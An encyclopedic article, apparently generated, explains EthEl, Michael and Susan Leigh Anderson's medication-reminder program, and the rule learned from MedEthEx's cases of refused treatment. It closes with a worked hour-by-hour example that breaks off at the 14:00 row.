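# EthEl, the medication-reminder agent, and its 2010 demonstration on a Nao robot

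## The problem of the refused medication and the ideas behind EthEl

EthEl is a computer program for a recurring problem in the care of older people, when a patient who is competent to decide refuses a medication that is due. A nurse would consider how much the dose matters and how firmly the patient is refusing, then ask again, let the matter rest or call a doctor. EthEl has to choose among the same options when a machine gives the reminders. Reminding the patient endlessly would treat an adult like a child, but if the machine gives up at once, the patient may come to harm that another reminder would have prevented.

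EthEl is the work of Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut who specializes in applied ethics. They are married, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, outlined EthEl briefly. They then wrote a separate paper on it for a symposium on AI in eldercare, held November 7–9, 2008, in Arlington, Virginia (dblp, *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008*). EthEl decides by a rule that another program learned from ethicists' verdicts on cases. In 2010 the Andersons installed the rule on Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Their Scientific American article *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) presented this as the first robot, to their knowledge, to rely on an ethical principle. The article also used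 the name EthEl for an imagined eldercare robot that would fetch drinks, carry messages and look after its own batteries, though the working program dealt only with medication.

### The case for machine ethics

The Andersons called their field machine ethics. It concerns how machines behave toward people, whereas computer ethics had traditionally studied how people use machines. Their case for it was partly practical, since self-driving cars, household robots and armed robotic vehicles can hurt people without safeguards. They also thought public fear of misbehaving machines might decide whether society lets researchers build autonomous ones.

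They also hoped their work would help philosophy. Programming an ethical theory requires making its details precise, which should expose gaps and contradictions that ethicists miss when they work with artificial examples. The refused medication is a fair test of that hope because it is a small, everyday case that poses problems for two well-known theories of right action.

### From moral arithmetic to prima facie duties

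Skeptics of the project held that ethics is not the sort of thing a machine can compute. The Andersons answered with act utilitarianism, which they traced to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. On this theory the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net good, with everyone it affects counting equally. If "good" means pleasure, the theory is already close to an algorithm. For each person, multiply the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from +2 to −2, for example) by its duration in days and by its probability. Then add up the results for everyone and choose the action with the highest total:

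total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose that missing a dose brings an even chance of two days' mild discomfort, which gives −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1. Another reminder would get the patient to take it but would certainly cause mild annoyance for a tenth of a day, which gives −1 × 0.1 × 1 = −0.1. The second result is less bad, so the machine should remind the patient. This calculation includes the patient's refusal only as annoyance and leaves out any right the patient may have to refuse. The Andersons accepted the general form of this criticism, that act utilitarianism can violate rights and sacrifice one person for the good of the rest, and that it takes no account of what people deserve. They kept the theory as evidence that at least one plausible theory is computable, and looked for a better one to build on.

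The Andersons chose the approach the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross set out in 1930. Ross listed seven basic duties that people have, including duties to keep promises, show gratitude, be just, do good and not cause harm. Each is a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. *Robot Be Good* gives the example that people should generally keep their promises, but someone who could prevent great harm by breaking a trivial promise should break it. The approach appealed to the Andersons because some of these duties concern consequences and others concern rights and justice, so it takes both sides of ethics into account.

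Ross, however, gave no procedure for deciding which duty takes priority when two of them conflict. Susan Anderson told UConn Today that this was why his approach was never widely adopted.

In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with two Greek philosophers, Susan Anderson rejects filling this gap with any fixed ranking of the duties, because that makes the top duty absolute. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics use such a ranking, with protecting humans always above obeying them and obedience always above the robot's own survival. The reminder case supports her objection. If the patient's freedom always came first, the machine would have to keep quiet while someone skipped a dose they needed to stay alive. If preventing harm always came first, it would have to pester the patient, or report them, over the slightest risk. A usable rule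 has to specify how much harm justifies how much interference, and the Andersons had a program learn one from cases.

### The duties at stake when a patient refuses

They drew the duties themselves from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), a standard work of medical ethics. Its four principles, three of which derive from Ross, leave fewer duties to balance than his seven.

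Respect for autonomy is the health professional's duty not to interfere with the patient's effective exercise of autonomy. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm the patient, and beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The remaining principle, justice, is the duty to distribute health services and burdens fairly. It plays no part in EthEl, because the dilemma concerns one patient's treatment and doesn't affect what anyone else receives. Justice would matter in the opening scene of *Robot Be Good*, where a robot faces two residents who both want the television remote.

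In the reminder task, reminding the patient too often or notifying the doctor too soon violates respect for autonomy. A missed dose counts under nonmaleficence if it would leave the patient worse off, and under beneficence if the patient would only forgo an improvement. This stretches nonmaleficence somewhat, from not doing harm to preventing harm that will follow if nobody steps in. The wider reading gives a machine with no other power over the patient a reason to speak up.

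Respect for autonomy also needs some unpacking, since not every "no" has the same standing. For a decision about one's own care to count as fully autonomous, it must be:

- intentional;
- informed by a sufficient understanding of the medical situation and of what is likely to happen without treatment;
- sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money;
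- sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, or values that are likely to change over time.

Competence alone does not satisfy this list. A competent adult may refuse a tablet because she cannot afford the next packet or because she has an irrational fear of side effects. Her decision is then not fully autonomous, so a nurse has good reason to ask again, and can also find out why she refused. For the robot, Anderson and Anderson assumed a competent adult patient, and none of the facts the doctor enters beforehand concerns why the patient might refuse.

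### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

To address how a list of duties could be put into a machine, the Andersons borrowed a distinction from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) sorts agents into four kinds. An ethical impact agent merely has effects that matter morally, as a watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor's popular version from 2009, gives the examples of cash machines that must pay out the right amount and cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground is near. A pill dispenser that locks after each dose would also be an implicit ethical agent.

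An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to a variety of situations and resolves conflicts between those principles. A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; a normal adult human is the standard example. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents because he considered implicit ones too modest a goal for robotics and full ones too ambitious.

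The Andersons wanted a machine to have an explicit ethical principle, chiefly so that it could justify its actions by explaining why they were right. An implicit reminder program, which has no such principle, would be easy to write. It might repeat the reminder every hour and call the doctor after three refusals, and if the programmer had good sense it might behave quite well, but it could not justify what it did. The Andersons compared this difference with Immanuel Kant's distinction between acting from a sense of duty and merely acting in accordance with it. They also expected people to question a machine's ability to act ethically, and to accept the machine only if its principles seemed reasonable to them. An explicit principle can be a bad one, but a critic can read it and find the fault, which is much harder when the ethics is scattered through a program's timings and thresholds.

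They also argued that no programmer can foresee every decision a robot will face. Forbidding the robot to do anything ethically risky would be safe, but it would also rule out much of the help it could give. A robot with a principle could apply it to new cases. For example, a robot that can decide who gets the remote could use the same principle to decide who gets to read a new book first. In support they cited the philosopher Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die. The network gave plausible answers to cases outside its training, yet Guarini concluded that principles are still necessary, partly to identify the morally relevant difference between two similar cases.

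This argument holds only for cases that the principle's terms can describe. A rule about harm, benefit and autonomy still applies to a drug that nobody had in mind when the program learned the rule, since a new drug only changes the values for the same duties. But the rule has no term for fairness between two patients who need the robot at the same moment.

Whether EthEl counts as an explicit agent depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Anderson and Anderson claimed in 2007 that it "minimally satisfies the requirements", within a constrained domain. They understood Moor to require a machine that can use an ethical principle to calculate the best action in ethical dilemmas, which EthEl does. But Moor wrote of a variety of situations, and EthEl handles only one type of dilemma. In the same year, he called explicit ethical robots "futuristic at the moment". He also allowed that the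 difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. EthEl is probably such a case, since it is built as an explicit agent but is close to an implicit one in the range of what it can handle.

### Acting rightly without consciousness

The Andersons argued that a machine can behave ethically without consciousness or free will. A common objection is that a moral agent must have free will and act intentionally, which requires consciousness. They replied that this confuses doing the right act with being morally responsible for it, two things Susan Anderson had distinguished in a 1995 paper. Responsibility may well require intention and free will, but doing the right act requires only that the machine's behavior fit what is morally correct in the situation. Justifying the act requires an acceptable principle that the machine can cite. If EthEl alerts the doctor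 when it should, the alert is right even though a machine sent it. If the alert is a mistake, it makes no sense to blame the program. Susan Anderson made the same distinction for driverless cars in Anderson and colleagues, where she held that people give the cars their rules and are responsible for the results.

Moor defended much the same position using the example of chess. A chess computer has no consciousness, but it can play chess because it takes in the necessary information and processes it well. He suggested that free will matters to human ethics largely because people have temptations to resist, while engineers could build a robot without temptations and repair it if it misbehaved.

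The Andersons had more difficulty with emotion. They granted that acting morally requires sensitivity to the suffering of others, and that in humans this requires empathy, which depends on having felt something similar. They still thought a machine could be trained to take suffering into account without feeling any itself, and added that emotions often lead people to act against their own principles. EthEl does not test their conjecture about training, because a doctor tells the program in advance how much harm a missed dose can do.

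Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. On that view, EthEl would be an instrument through which the Andersons and the doctor act. The practical question would remain, since a reminder could still come too often or too late. The chess comparison has a more serious weakness, because the rules of chess settle who has won but no such rules settle whether the machine was right to call the doctor. Moor recognized that people judge ethical decisions by fuzzy standards and often disagree, so he proposed assessing a robot mainly by the justifications it can offer. This makes an explicit principle even more important.

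### Why the Andersons began with medicine

The Andersons believed that the ethical standard was least disputed in medicine, which made it a sensible place to start. Biomedical ethics grew out of problems that health workers, insurers and hospital ethics boards had to resolve, so its practitioners had argued over more real cases than other ethicists had. The Andersons saw a consensus "beginning to emerge" from these discussions. They also argued that agreement should come more easily in medicine because its goal, the best possible health of the patient, is itself ethically defensible. A business may simply want as much money as possible, and a lawyer may have to serve a guilty client, so ethics in those fields only limits how people pursue some other goal.

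Anderson and Anderson did not think that disagreement on other moral questions meant that all moral views are equally good. Ethicists still disagree about some questions, such as abortion, and a machine's principles can be no more complete than current ethical theory. Anderson and Anderson wanted a theory to be consistent and open to updates as ethicists settle more questions. In 2010 they held that, in the meantime, machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree.

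That restriction makes the approach depend on knowing where ethicists agree. The Andersons assumed that bioethicists agreed on the right answers to the cases from which the program learned its rule, and EthEl's decisions can be no more reliable than that assumption.

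## The rule learned from cases of refused treatment, 2005 to 2007

EthEl's rule came from MedEthEx, an advice program for health workers that the Andersons built with Chris Armen, who taught at Amherst College. They described an early version in 2005 at a symposium on AI in eldercare and published two fuller accounts the next year. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), an AI conference paper, describes the program, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), a journal article, explains the learning method.

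MedEthEx dealt with one type of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment to a competent adult patient, who has refused it. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final, but cannot force the treatment on the patient.

A worker who consulted MedEthEx answered questions about the case. The program converted the answers into duty levels, applied its rule and recommended one of the two actions. The team built an adviser before an autonomous machine partly because a user could supply facts that a machine would struggle to gather. The public would also probably accept an adviser more easily, since a person would still decide whether to follow the advice.

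### How MedEthEx scored a refusal

The scale from −2 to +2 resembles the one in Jeremy, the team's earlier program for Bentham's moral arithmetic. Jeremy's users entered the likelihood of each effect separately, while MedEthEx had only one number per duty for each action, which had to cover the intensity of the effect, its duration and the number of people affected. For refused treatment, Anderson and colleagues defined the levels as follows:

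| Level | Respect for autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Follows the patient's wishes; the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous | Likely prevents severe harm | Likely improves quality of life significantly |
| +1 | Follows the patient's wishes; the worker believes the decision is not fully autonomous | Likely prevents some harm | Likely improves quality of life somewhat |
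| 0 | Not used | Likely neither causes nor prevents harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life |
| −1 | Tries again to change the patient's mind | Likely causes some preventable harm | The other action would likely have brought some improvement |
| −2 | Not used | Likely causes severe preventable harm | The other action would likely have brought significant improvement |

Autonomy never has a level of 0 or −2, because both actions affect the patient's autonomy and neither involves force. The definitions cover only likely effects, so it is unclear which level a one-in-ten risk of death should get.

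With these definitions, the dilemma has 18 cases. Trying again always has an autonomy level of −1, while accepting the refusal has +1 or +2, depending on whether it is fully autonomous. The preventable harm can be nil, some or severe, and the benefit at stake can be nil, some or significant, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 combinations.

Each case the program learned from also had to include the correct action. The team extrapolated these answers from similar cases in *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for patients who cannot make their own. The team also relied on the judgment of its own ethicist, Susan Anderson, whose views it took to reflect a general consensus.

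### Learning from the first two cases

MedEthEx used inductive logic programming, which builds logical rules from examples, to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another, or "supersedes" it. Such a rule has one or more clauses, each of which sets minimum values for the differentials. If any clause is true, the first action supersedes the second.

Each training case gave the program two examples. The rule should be true when the correct action was listed first and false when the two actions were swapped. The program started with a rule that every action supersedes every other. It then tightened the rule or added clauses until it was true for all the correct orderings and false for all the swapped ones.

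In the conference paper, Anderson and colleagues started with a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of an irrational fear. His refusal is not fully autonomous, so accepting it has an autonomy level of only +1. The correct action is to try again to change his mind.

| Refusal from irrational fear | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again (correct) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
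| Accept | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Differential (try again minus accept) | −2 | +4 | +4 |

The program's first hypothesis was to prefer an action that is at least 1 better on nonmaleficence:

Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1

Here Δ is the differential. The hypothesis fits the case because trying again is 4 better than accepting on nonmaleficence, but it does not include autonomy.

In the second case, the patient refuses the antibiotic because his long-held religious beliefs forbid medication. He will probably die without it, as in the first case, but this refusal is fully autonomous. Accepting it therefore has an autonomy level of +2 and is the correct action. The team reasoned that the decision concerns the patient's own body, and a competent adult should control what others do to it.

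| Refusal from religious belief | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept (correct) | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Differential (accept minus try again) | +3 | −4 | −4 |

The hypothesized rule fails here. Accepting is 4 worse than trying again on nonmaleficence, so the rule does not prefer accepting and wrongly prefers trying again.

To stop the rule from preferring the wrong action, the program added a limit on autonomy. Trying again was 2 worse on autonomy in the fear case and 3 worse in the religious case, so a minimum of −2 admits it in the fear case and excludes it in the religious one. The program also needed a second clause under which accepting could win despite the harm. The repaired rule was:

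(Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2) or (Δautonomy ≥ 3)

A one-point difference on the autonomy scale determines whether the worker should argue with a patient who is likely to die. The user has to judge whether the patient is refusing treatment out of fear or faith, and will get the wrong advice if that judgment is wrong.

### The full training set and the final rule

The journal article trained MedEthEx on four cases. The religious refusal was one of them, but the fear case was not. In the other three, none of the refusals is fully autonomous:

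- A patient refuses medication that could only relieve some symptoms of a virus that must run its course. He has heard untrue rumors that the medication is unsafe. The doctor should accept the refusal, because so little good is at stake.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
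- A patient refuses simple, safe cosmetic surgery to remove a very large noncancerous growth on his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, but he has resigned himself to being an outcast, and the doctor believes that depression is behind the refusal. The doctor should try again, because the surgery could greatly improve his life.

Subtracting the levels of the incorrect action from those of the correct one gives these differentials:

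| Refused treatment | Correct action | Δautonomy | Δnonmaleficence | Δbeneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (religious belief) | Accept | +3 | −4 | −4 |
| Symptom relief (false rumors) | Accept | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Chemotherapy (denial) | Try again | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Cosmetic surgery (depression) | Try again | −2 | 0 | +4 |

MedEthEx learned one clause from each case. Together the four clauses are the final rule, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any of them:

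| Clause in symbols | In words | Effect when a patient refuses treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Δautonomy ≥ 3 | The action is at least 3 better on autonomy, whatever the harm or lost benefit | Accept every fully autonomous refusal |
| Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 | The action is at most 1 worse on autonomy, at most 1 worse on nonmaleficence and at most 3 worse on beneficence | Accept a less than fully autonomous refusal if it does no harm and costs the patient at most some benefit |
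| Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 | The action is at least 1 better on nonmaleficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to any preventable harm |
| Δautonomy ≥ −2 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 | The action is at least 3 better on beneficence and at most 2 worse on autonomy | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would cost the patient a significant benefit |

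Each threshold is the loosest whole number that still excludes the swapped examples. For instance, the minimum of 3 on beneficence comes from the patient with the virus. In his case, trying again would be better by 2 on beneficence, and that difference must not be enough to justify trying again.

The two papers differ on one number. In the clause learned from the symptom-relief case, the autonomy differential must be at least +1 in the conference paper and at least −1 in the journal article. The difference has no effect for refused treatment, where the autonomy differential is always ±2 or ±3. It could matter if someone used the rule for another task, because with −1, two actions with identical levels would each supersede the other, which is a contradiction.

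Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler design, which would have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the results, because they thought weights could not express how the duties relate to one another. Their training cases support this. Let a, n and b be the positive weights of autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores higher only if 2n + 2b is greater than 2a, so n + b must be greater than a. In the religious case, accepting scores higher only if 3a is greater than 4n + 4b, so n + b must be less than three quarters of a. No set of weights can meet both conditions, but the clauses fit both cases because they treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive.

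### Checking the other 14 cases

The team used 4 of the 18 possible cases for training, which left 14 to test the rule on. All nine fully autonomous refusals come out as "accept". For the nine that are not fully autonomous, the rule gives these answers:

| Preventable harm | No benefit at stake | Some benefit at stake | Significant benefit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept (training case) | Try again (training case) |
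| Some | Try again | Try again (training case) | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and Anderson reported in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) that the rule gave the correct answer in all 14 remaining cases. One of their examples is a milder version of the religious refusal, in which the antibiotic would probably prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe. Accepting the refusal has levels of +2, −1 and −1 for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, while trying again has −1, +1 and +1. Accepting is still 3 better on autonomy, so it is preferable under the rule.

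Of the 14 answers derived from the 4 training cases, 12 follow by simple comparison, which makes the result less impressive. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one when less is at stake. Eight of the answers follow from this comparison alone.

Only two cases required the program to go beyond what its four training cases implied. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent harm but bring no other benefit. The chemotherapy case does not settle them because that patient also stood to lose some benefit. The program extended "try again" to them because it was biased toward clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. Its answer is reasonable, but another learning program could have fitted the same four cases and left these two undecided.

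The check was also not independent, because the team judged the 14 answers by the same reading of Buchanan and Brock that had supplied the training answers. The result shows that four clauses can reproduce one consistent set of verdicts, but it provides no new evidence that the verdicts are right. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, doubt that ethicists' intuitions are a sound basis for machine ethics. They cite research suggesting that morally irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions do not differ significantly from ordinary people's.

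The Andersons believed the program had found a principle that was implicit in ethicists' judgments but that nobody had stated before. They also pointed out that it agrees with Ross's view that causing or allowing harm is worse than failing to help. Under the rule, any preventable harm justifies another attempt at persuasion, but a lost benefit does so only if it is significant. Much of this difference was already in the training answers, according to which the doctor should accept the loss of some symptom relief but contest the loss of a few months of life. The program contributed exact thresholds derived from those answers.

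MedEthEx learned only how to balance the duties, because the team chose the three duties and the scale beforehand. In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2011) proposed that a system learn the duties as well, through dialogue with ethicists.

### Different wordings of the same rule

The journal article also states the rule in one English sentence: a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it "isn't fully autonomous" and there is "any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence". This gives the same result as the four clauses in all 18 cases. The 2009 version replaces the health worker with a doctor but keeps the autonomy condition, which Hooker and Kim also include when they quote the rule.

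*Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson's 2010 Scientific American article, omits the condition. They wrote that a health care robot should challenge a patient's decision "whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm" or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. They mentioned autonomy only to note that the challenge violates it.

Under this shortened rule, taken literally, the robot would challenge the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds. That is the opposite of the answer that led the program to put a limit on autonomy. The shortened rule gives the wrong answer in 7 of the 18 cases, which are all the fully autonomous refusals that would lead to harm or the loss of a significant benefit for the patient. A diagram in the print edition is further from the learned rule, because it lists the criteria as doing good, preventing harm and being fair,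 with fairness in place of autonomy.

The Andersons do not explain the omission in the article. They may have shortened the rule for a general audience, or they may have thought the condition was out of place for a robot that has no information about why a patient is refusing. The article's assumption that the patient is competent cannot replace the condition, because a competent patient's refusal may still not be fully autonomous. The clauses are a better source than the article for the rule that MedEthEx learned.

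Even the complete English sentence depends on how MedEthEx scored autonomy. The clauses contain only numbers, and "isn't fully autonomous" translates Δautonomy ≥ −2. That translation is correct for refused treatment because trying again has an autonomy level of −1 there and accepting the refusal has +1 or +2. EthEl notifies the overseer instead of trying again, so the meaning of the same number depends on the autonomy levels that EthEl assigns to its own actions.

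## How EthEl decides when to remind and when to notify, 2008

Researchers at the November 2008 symposium on AI in eldercare watched a video of a simple mobile robot that did little except set and give reminders. In *Machine Ethics Panel at the AAAI 2008 Fall Symposium*, a post on the Moral Machines blog, Michael Anderson (2008) described what he thought the robot did wrong. It asked the woman in its care whether she had taken her medication, asked to see her empty pill box and then lectured her on how important the medication was. A relative watched the exchange over the internet, and nothing in the video suggested that the woman knew. The robot also promised to remind her when her favorite television show and "the game" were on. When the show started, she had guests and told the robot to go away. It replied "You don't love me anymore", which delighted the guests, and slunk off.

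Anderson thought the pill-box request and the lecture were paternalistic if the woman was a competent adult, though he noted that the video gave little background. He also objected to the apparent invasion of her privacy. He doubted that such a simple robot could handle a promise that conflicted with a more important duty, and he thought the remark about love would lead vulnerable people to expect a relationship the robot could not provide. He concluded that concern about the ethical behavior of machines was overdue if a machine that only gave reminders could raise all these problems.

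EthEl deals with only the first of these faults. Its three duties let it weigh the harm that nagging does to the patient's autonomy against the harm of a missed dose. None of the duties covers privacy, promises or pretended affection, so a robot with EthEl's rule could still let a relative watch the patient in secret.

### The two papers of 2008

The Andersons presented EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", at the same symposium. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) takes up eight pages of a volume that also covers smart wheelchairs, fall detection and robotic companions. An earlier version dates from March of that year, and the reference list of *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) places it at a conference on human-robot interaction in Amsterdam. The wording of the title changed from "eldercare robot" in March to "eldercare system" in November. "System"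 is more accurate because EthEl was then a prototype program that the Andersons had not yet put on Nao.

In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the philosophers Lucas and Comstock worked through EthEl's decisions with numbers for an imaginary patient named Edith. They cited the work under its March title but placed it at the November symposium, so their account could rest on either version. As they describe it, EthEl first chooses whether to remind Edith. If she keeps refusing, it chooses whether to notify the overseer. If it does not, it continues to remind her occasionally. The process ends when Edith takes the medication, when EthEl notifies the overseer, or when there is no longer any harm to prevent or benefit to gain.

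### What the overseer enters

EthEl needs some facts about the medication before it can make either choice. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson listed five inputs from the overseer:

- the time at which the patient should take the medication;
- the maximum harm that could occur if the patient does not take it;
- how long it would take for this maximum harm to occur;
- the maximum good to expect from taking it;
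- how long it would take for this benefit to be lost.

EthEl measures elapsed time from the time of the dose. The two maximums limit how far the levels for nonmaleficence and beneficence can move, and the two durations determine how fast they move. Harm and benefit have separate durations because they can change at different rates. For instance, a patient could lose the benefit of a dose within a few hours, while any harm takes days to appear.

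None of the inputs concerns autonomy, so the program supplies the autonomy levels itself. This makes EthEl easy to set up, because a doctor can enter the five facts when prescribing the medication and doesn't have to be present when the patient refuses it.

### How waiting changes the duty levels

A short delay in taking a dose usually doesn't affect the patient's health. The reasons to interfere get stronger as the delay continues, and EthEl represents this by changing the duty levels over time.

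The Andersons outlined the calculation in their 2007 article. The program works out how much the levels should change over time from the maximum harm or good and the number of hours it takes for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. It adds this amount to the levels for reminding and subtracts it from the levels for not reminding. Once the patient has disregarded a reminder, it does the same for notifying and not notifying.

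Lucas and Comstock gave these levels for Edith at successive times, which they labeled t1, t4 and t6:

| Time | Action | Autonomy | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | Remind | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| t1 | Do not remind | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| t4 | Remind | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| t6 | Remind | −1 | +2 | +2 |

At t1 Edith is an hour late but could easily wait longer without harm. A reminder would do no good yet and would be mildly disrespectful, so EthEl stays silent. By t4 not taking the medication considerably threatens her well-being. At t6 a reminder has the highest possible levels for preventing harm and doing good, and EthEl reminds her. The reminder's level for respecting her autonomy has stayed at −1 throughout.

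Lucas and Comstock explained EthEl's choice at t1 by adding up the levels for each action. Reminding totals −1 and not reminding totals 2, so EthEl does not remind. This appears to be their own simplification, because the Andersons had rejected adding up duties in favor of a rule that compares them one at a time. Lucas and Comstock also quoted the Andersons' description of that rule as a set of lower limits on differentials.

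The two methods agree at t1, but they can disagree later. Suppose that not reminding keeps its autonomy level of +2 and its zeros. Reminding totals 3 at t6, which is more than 2, so by addition EthEl should speak up. Under the learned rule it should stay silent, because not reminding is still 3 better on autonomy:

Δautonomy = +2 − (−1) = +3

If not reminding had a value of +2 for autonomy, EthEl would never remind anyone, because that value satisfies the clause under which a fully autonomous refusal is always accepted, whatever the harm. Lowering the nonmaleficence and beneficence values for not reminding, as the 2007 outline requires, would not change this.

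The learned rule produces a reminder only if the autonomy level of not reminding is +1 by the time something is at stake. MedEthEx used +1 for following the wishes of a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous. That level is sensible for someone who has forgotten a tablet, since forgetting is not a decision, but it is harder to defend for someone who has thought about the medication and refused it. The overseer's five inputs do not distinguish these two patients, so EthEl would have to treat them alike.

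Lucas and Comstock took EthEl to be a machine that would never override a fully autonomous patient. This is true of its rule, but the rule protects an actual patient only if the program gives that patient's refusal a level of +2. A program that did so for everyone would be useless as a reminder.

### The two comparisons

With levels of +1 for leaving the patient alone and −1 for interfering, the autonomy differential is always −2 from the side of interference. The four clauses then reduce to a short test. Interfering is preferable if it is:

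- at least 1 better on nonmaleficence, or
- at least 3 better on beneficence.

The differentials are larger than the levels because the program raises the levels of one action while lowering those of the other. If a missed dose would now cause some harm, reminding has +1 on nonmaleficence and not reminding has −1, and the differential of 2 is enough to pass the test. If the patient would only lose some benefit, the differential on beneficence is also 2, but that is not enough. Losing a significant benefit gives a differential of 4, which passes.

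The same two-part test applies to notifying. Anderson and Anderson wrote that the robot notifies the overseer only when the patient could be harmed, or could lose considerable benefit, by not taking the medication.

If reminding and notifying had the same levels at the same time, however, both would become preferable at the same moment. EthEl could then email the doctor as soon as the patient said no to the first reminder.

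Treating notifying as a more serious violation of autonomy, with a level of −2, would not solve the problem. The autonomy differential would then be −3, and no amount of harm could justify notifying under the learned rule. A call to the doctor does seem more intrusive than a second reminder, since it brings another person into the patient's decision, but MedEthEx never gave autonomy a −2, because neither of its actions involved force.

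The rule can therefore permit notifying only if it has the same autonomy level as reminding, and the two must differ in timing instead. The 2007 outline provides for this, because the levels for notifying begin to change only after the patient disregards a reminder. This gives the patient some time to reconsider before EthEl involves anyone else.

### Why too many reminders or an early notification violates autonomy

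Reminding the patient too often or notifying the overseer too soon would take a decision away from the patient without good enough reason. A competent adult may want to finish breakfast before taking a tablet, and a robot that reminds them every few minutes makes that choice unpleasant. Notifying too soon is worse in one respect, because the doctor may be told that the patient refused the tablet when the patient has only put it off.

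EthEl has no separate measure of annoyance. In the figures from Lucas and Comstock, a reminder has an autonomy level of −1 whether it comes at t1 or at t6, with no added penalty for repeated reminders. EthEl can avoid nagging only by waiting until the other two duties outweigh that fixed penalty.

For the same reason, the rule alone cannot determine how often EthEl should repeat a reminder. Once enough harm is at stake, reminding stays preferable at every later moment. If the program applied the rule every minute and nothing else changed, it would remind the patient every minute. Lucas and Comstock used the example of a reminder every five minutes, which was apparently their own. The Andersons claimed in 2010 that the principle determines the frequency, but this requires each reminder to reset the levels in some way. A reset is easy to justify because a patient who has just heard one reminder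 gains very little from another.

### An example hour by hour

The following calculation illustrates the effect of the five inputs with particular medications. It uses the learned rule and the range of levels in Edith's case, but the medications, their hours and the simple linear function of time were chosen for the example.

Let M be the maximum harm, with 1 for some harm and 2 for severe harm. Let T be the number of hours until that harm occurs and t the number of hours on the clock. The harm at stake is:

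harm at stake = M × t / T

The same formula gives the benefit at stake, using the maximum good and the hours until that good is lost. EthEl rounds each result to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, and caps it at the maximum. This level is positive for interfering and negative for waiting. The clock for the next reminder restarts after each reminder, while the clock for notifying starts when the patient disregards the first reminder.

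The duty levels must be rounded because the rule depends on whole numbers. With fractions, half a point of harm would give a nonmaleficence differential of exactly 1. If no benefit were at stake, reminding would then be preferable under one clause and not reminding under another.

The first patient has a heart medication due at 08:00. Missing it could cause severe harm within 12 hours, and its significant benefit would be lost over the same period. Both maximums are therefore 2, and both levels rise by one sixth of a point per hour. The table shows the differentials for reminding minus not reminding up to 11:00, and for notifying minus not notifying after that.

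| Time | Harm and benefit at stake | Rounded | Δautonomy | Δnonmaleficence | Δbeneficence | EthEl's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 0.00 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 09:00 | 0.17 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 10:00 | 0.33 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 11:00 | 0.50 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | Remind |
| 12:00 | 0.17 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 13:00 | 0.33 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 14:00 | 0.50 | 1 | −2 | +2 | +2 | Notify |

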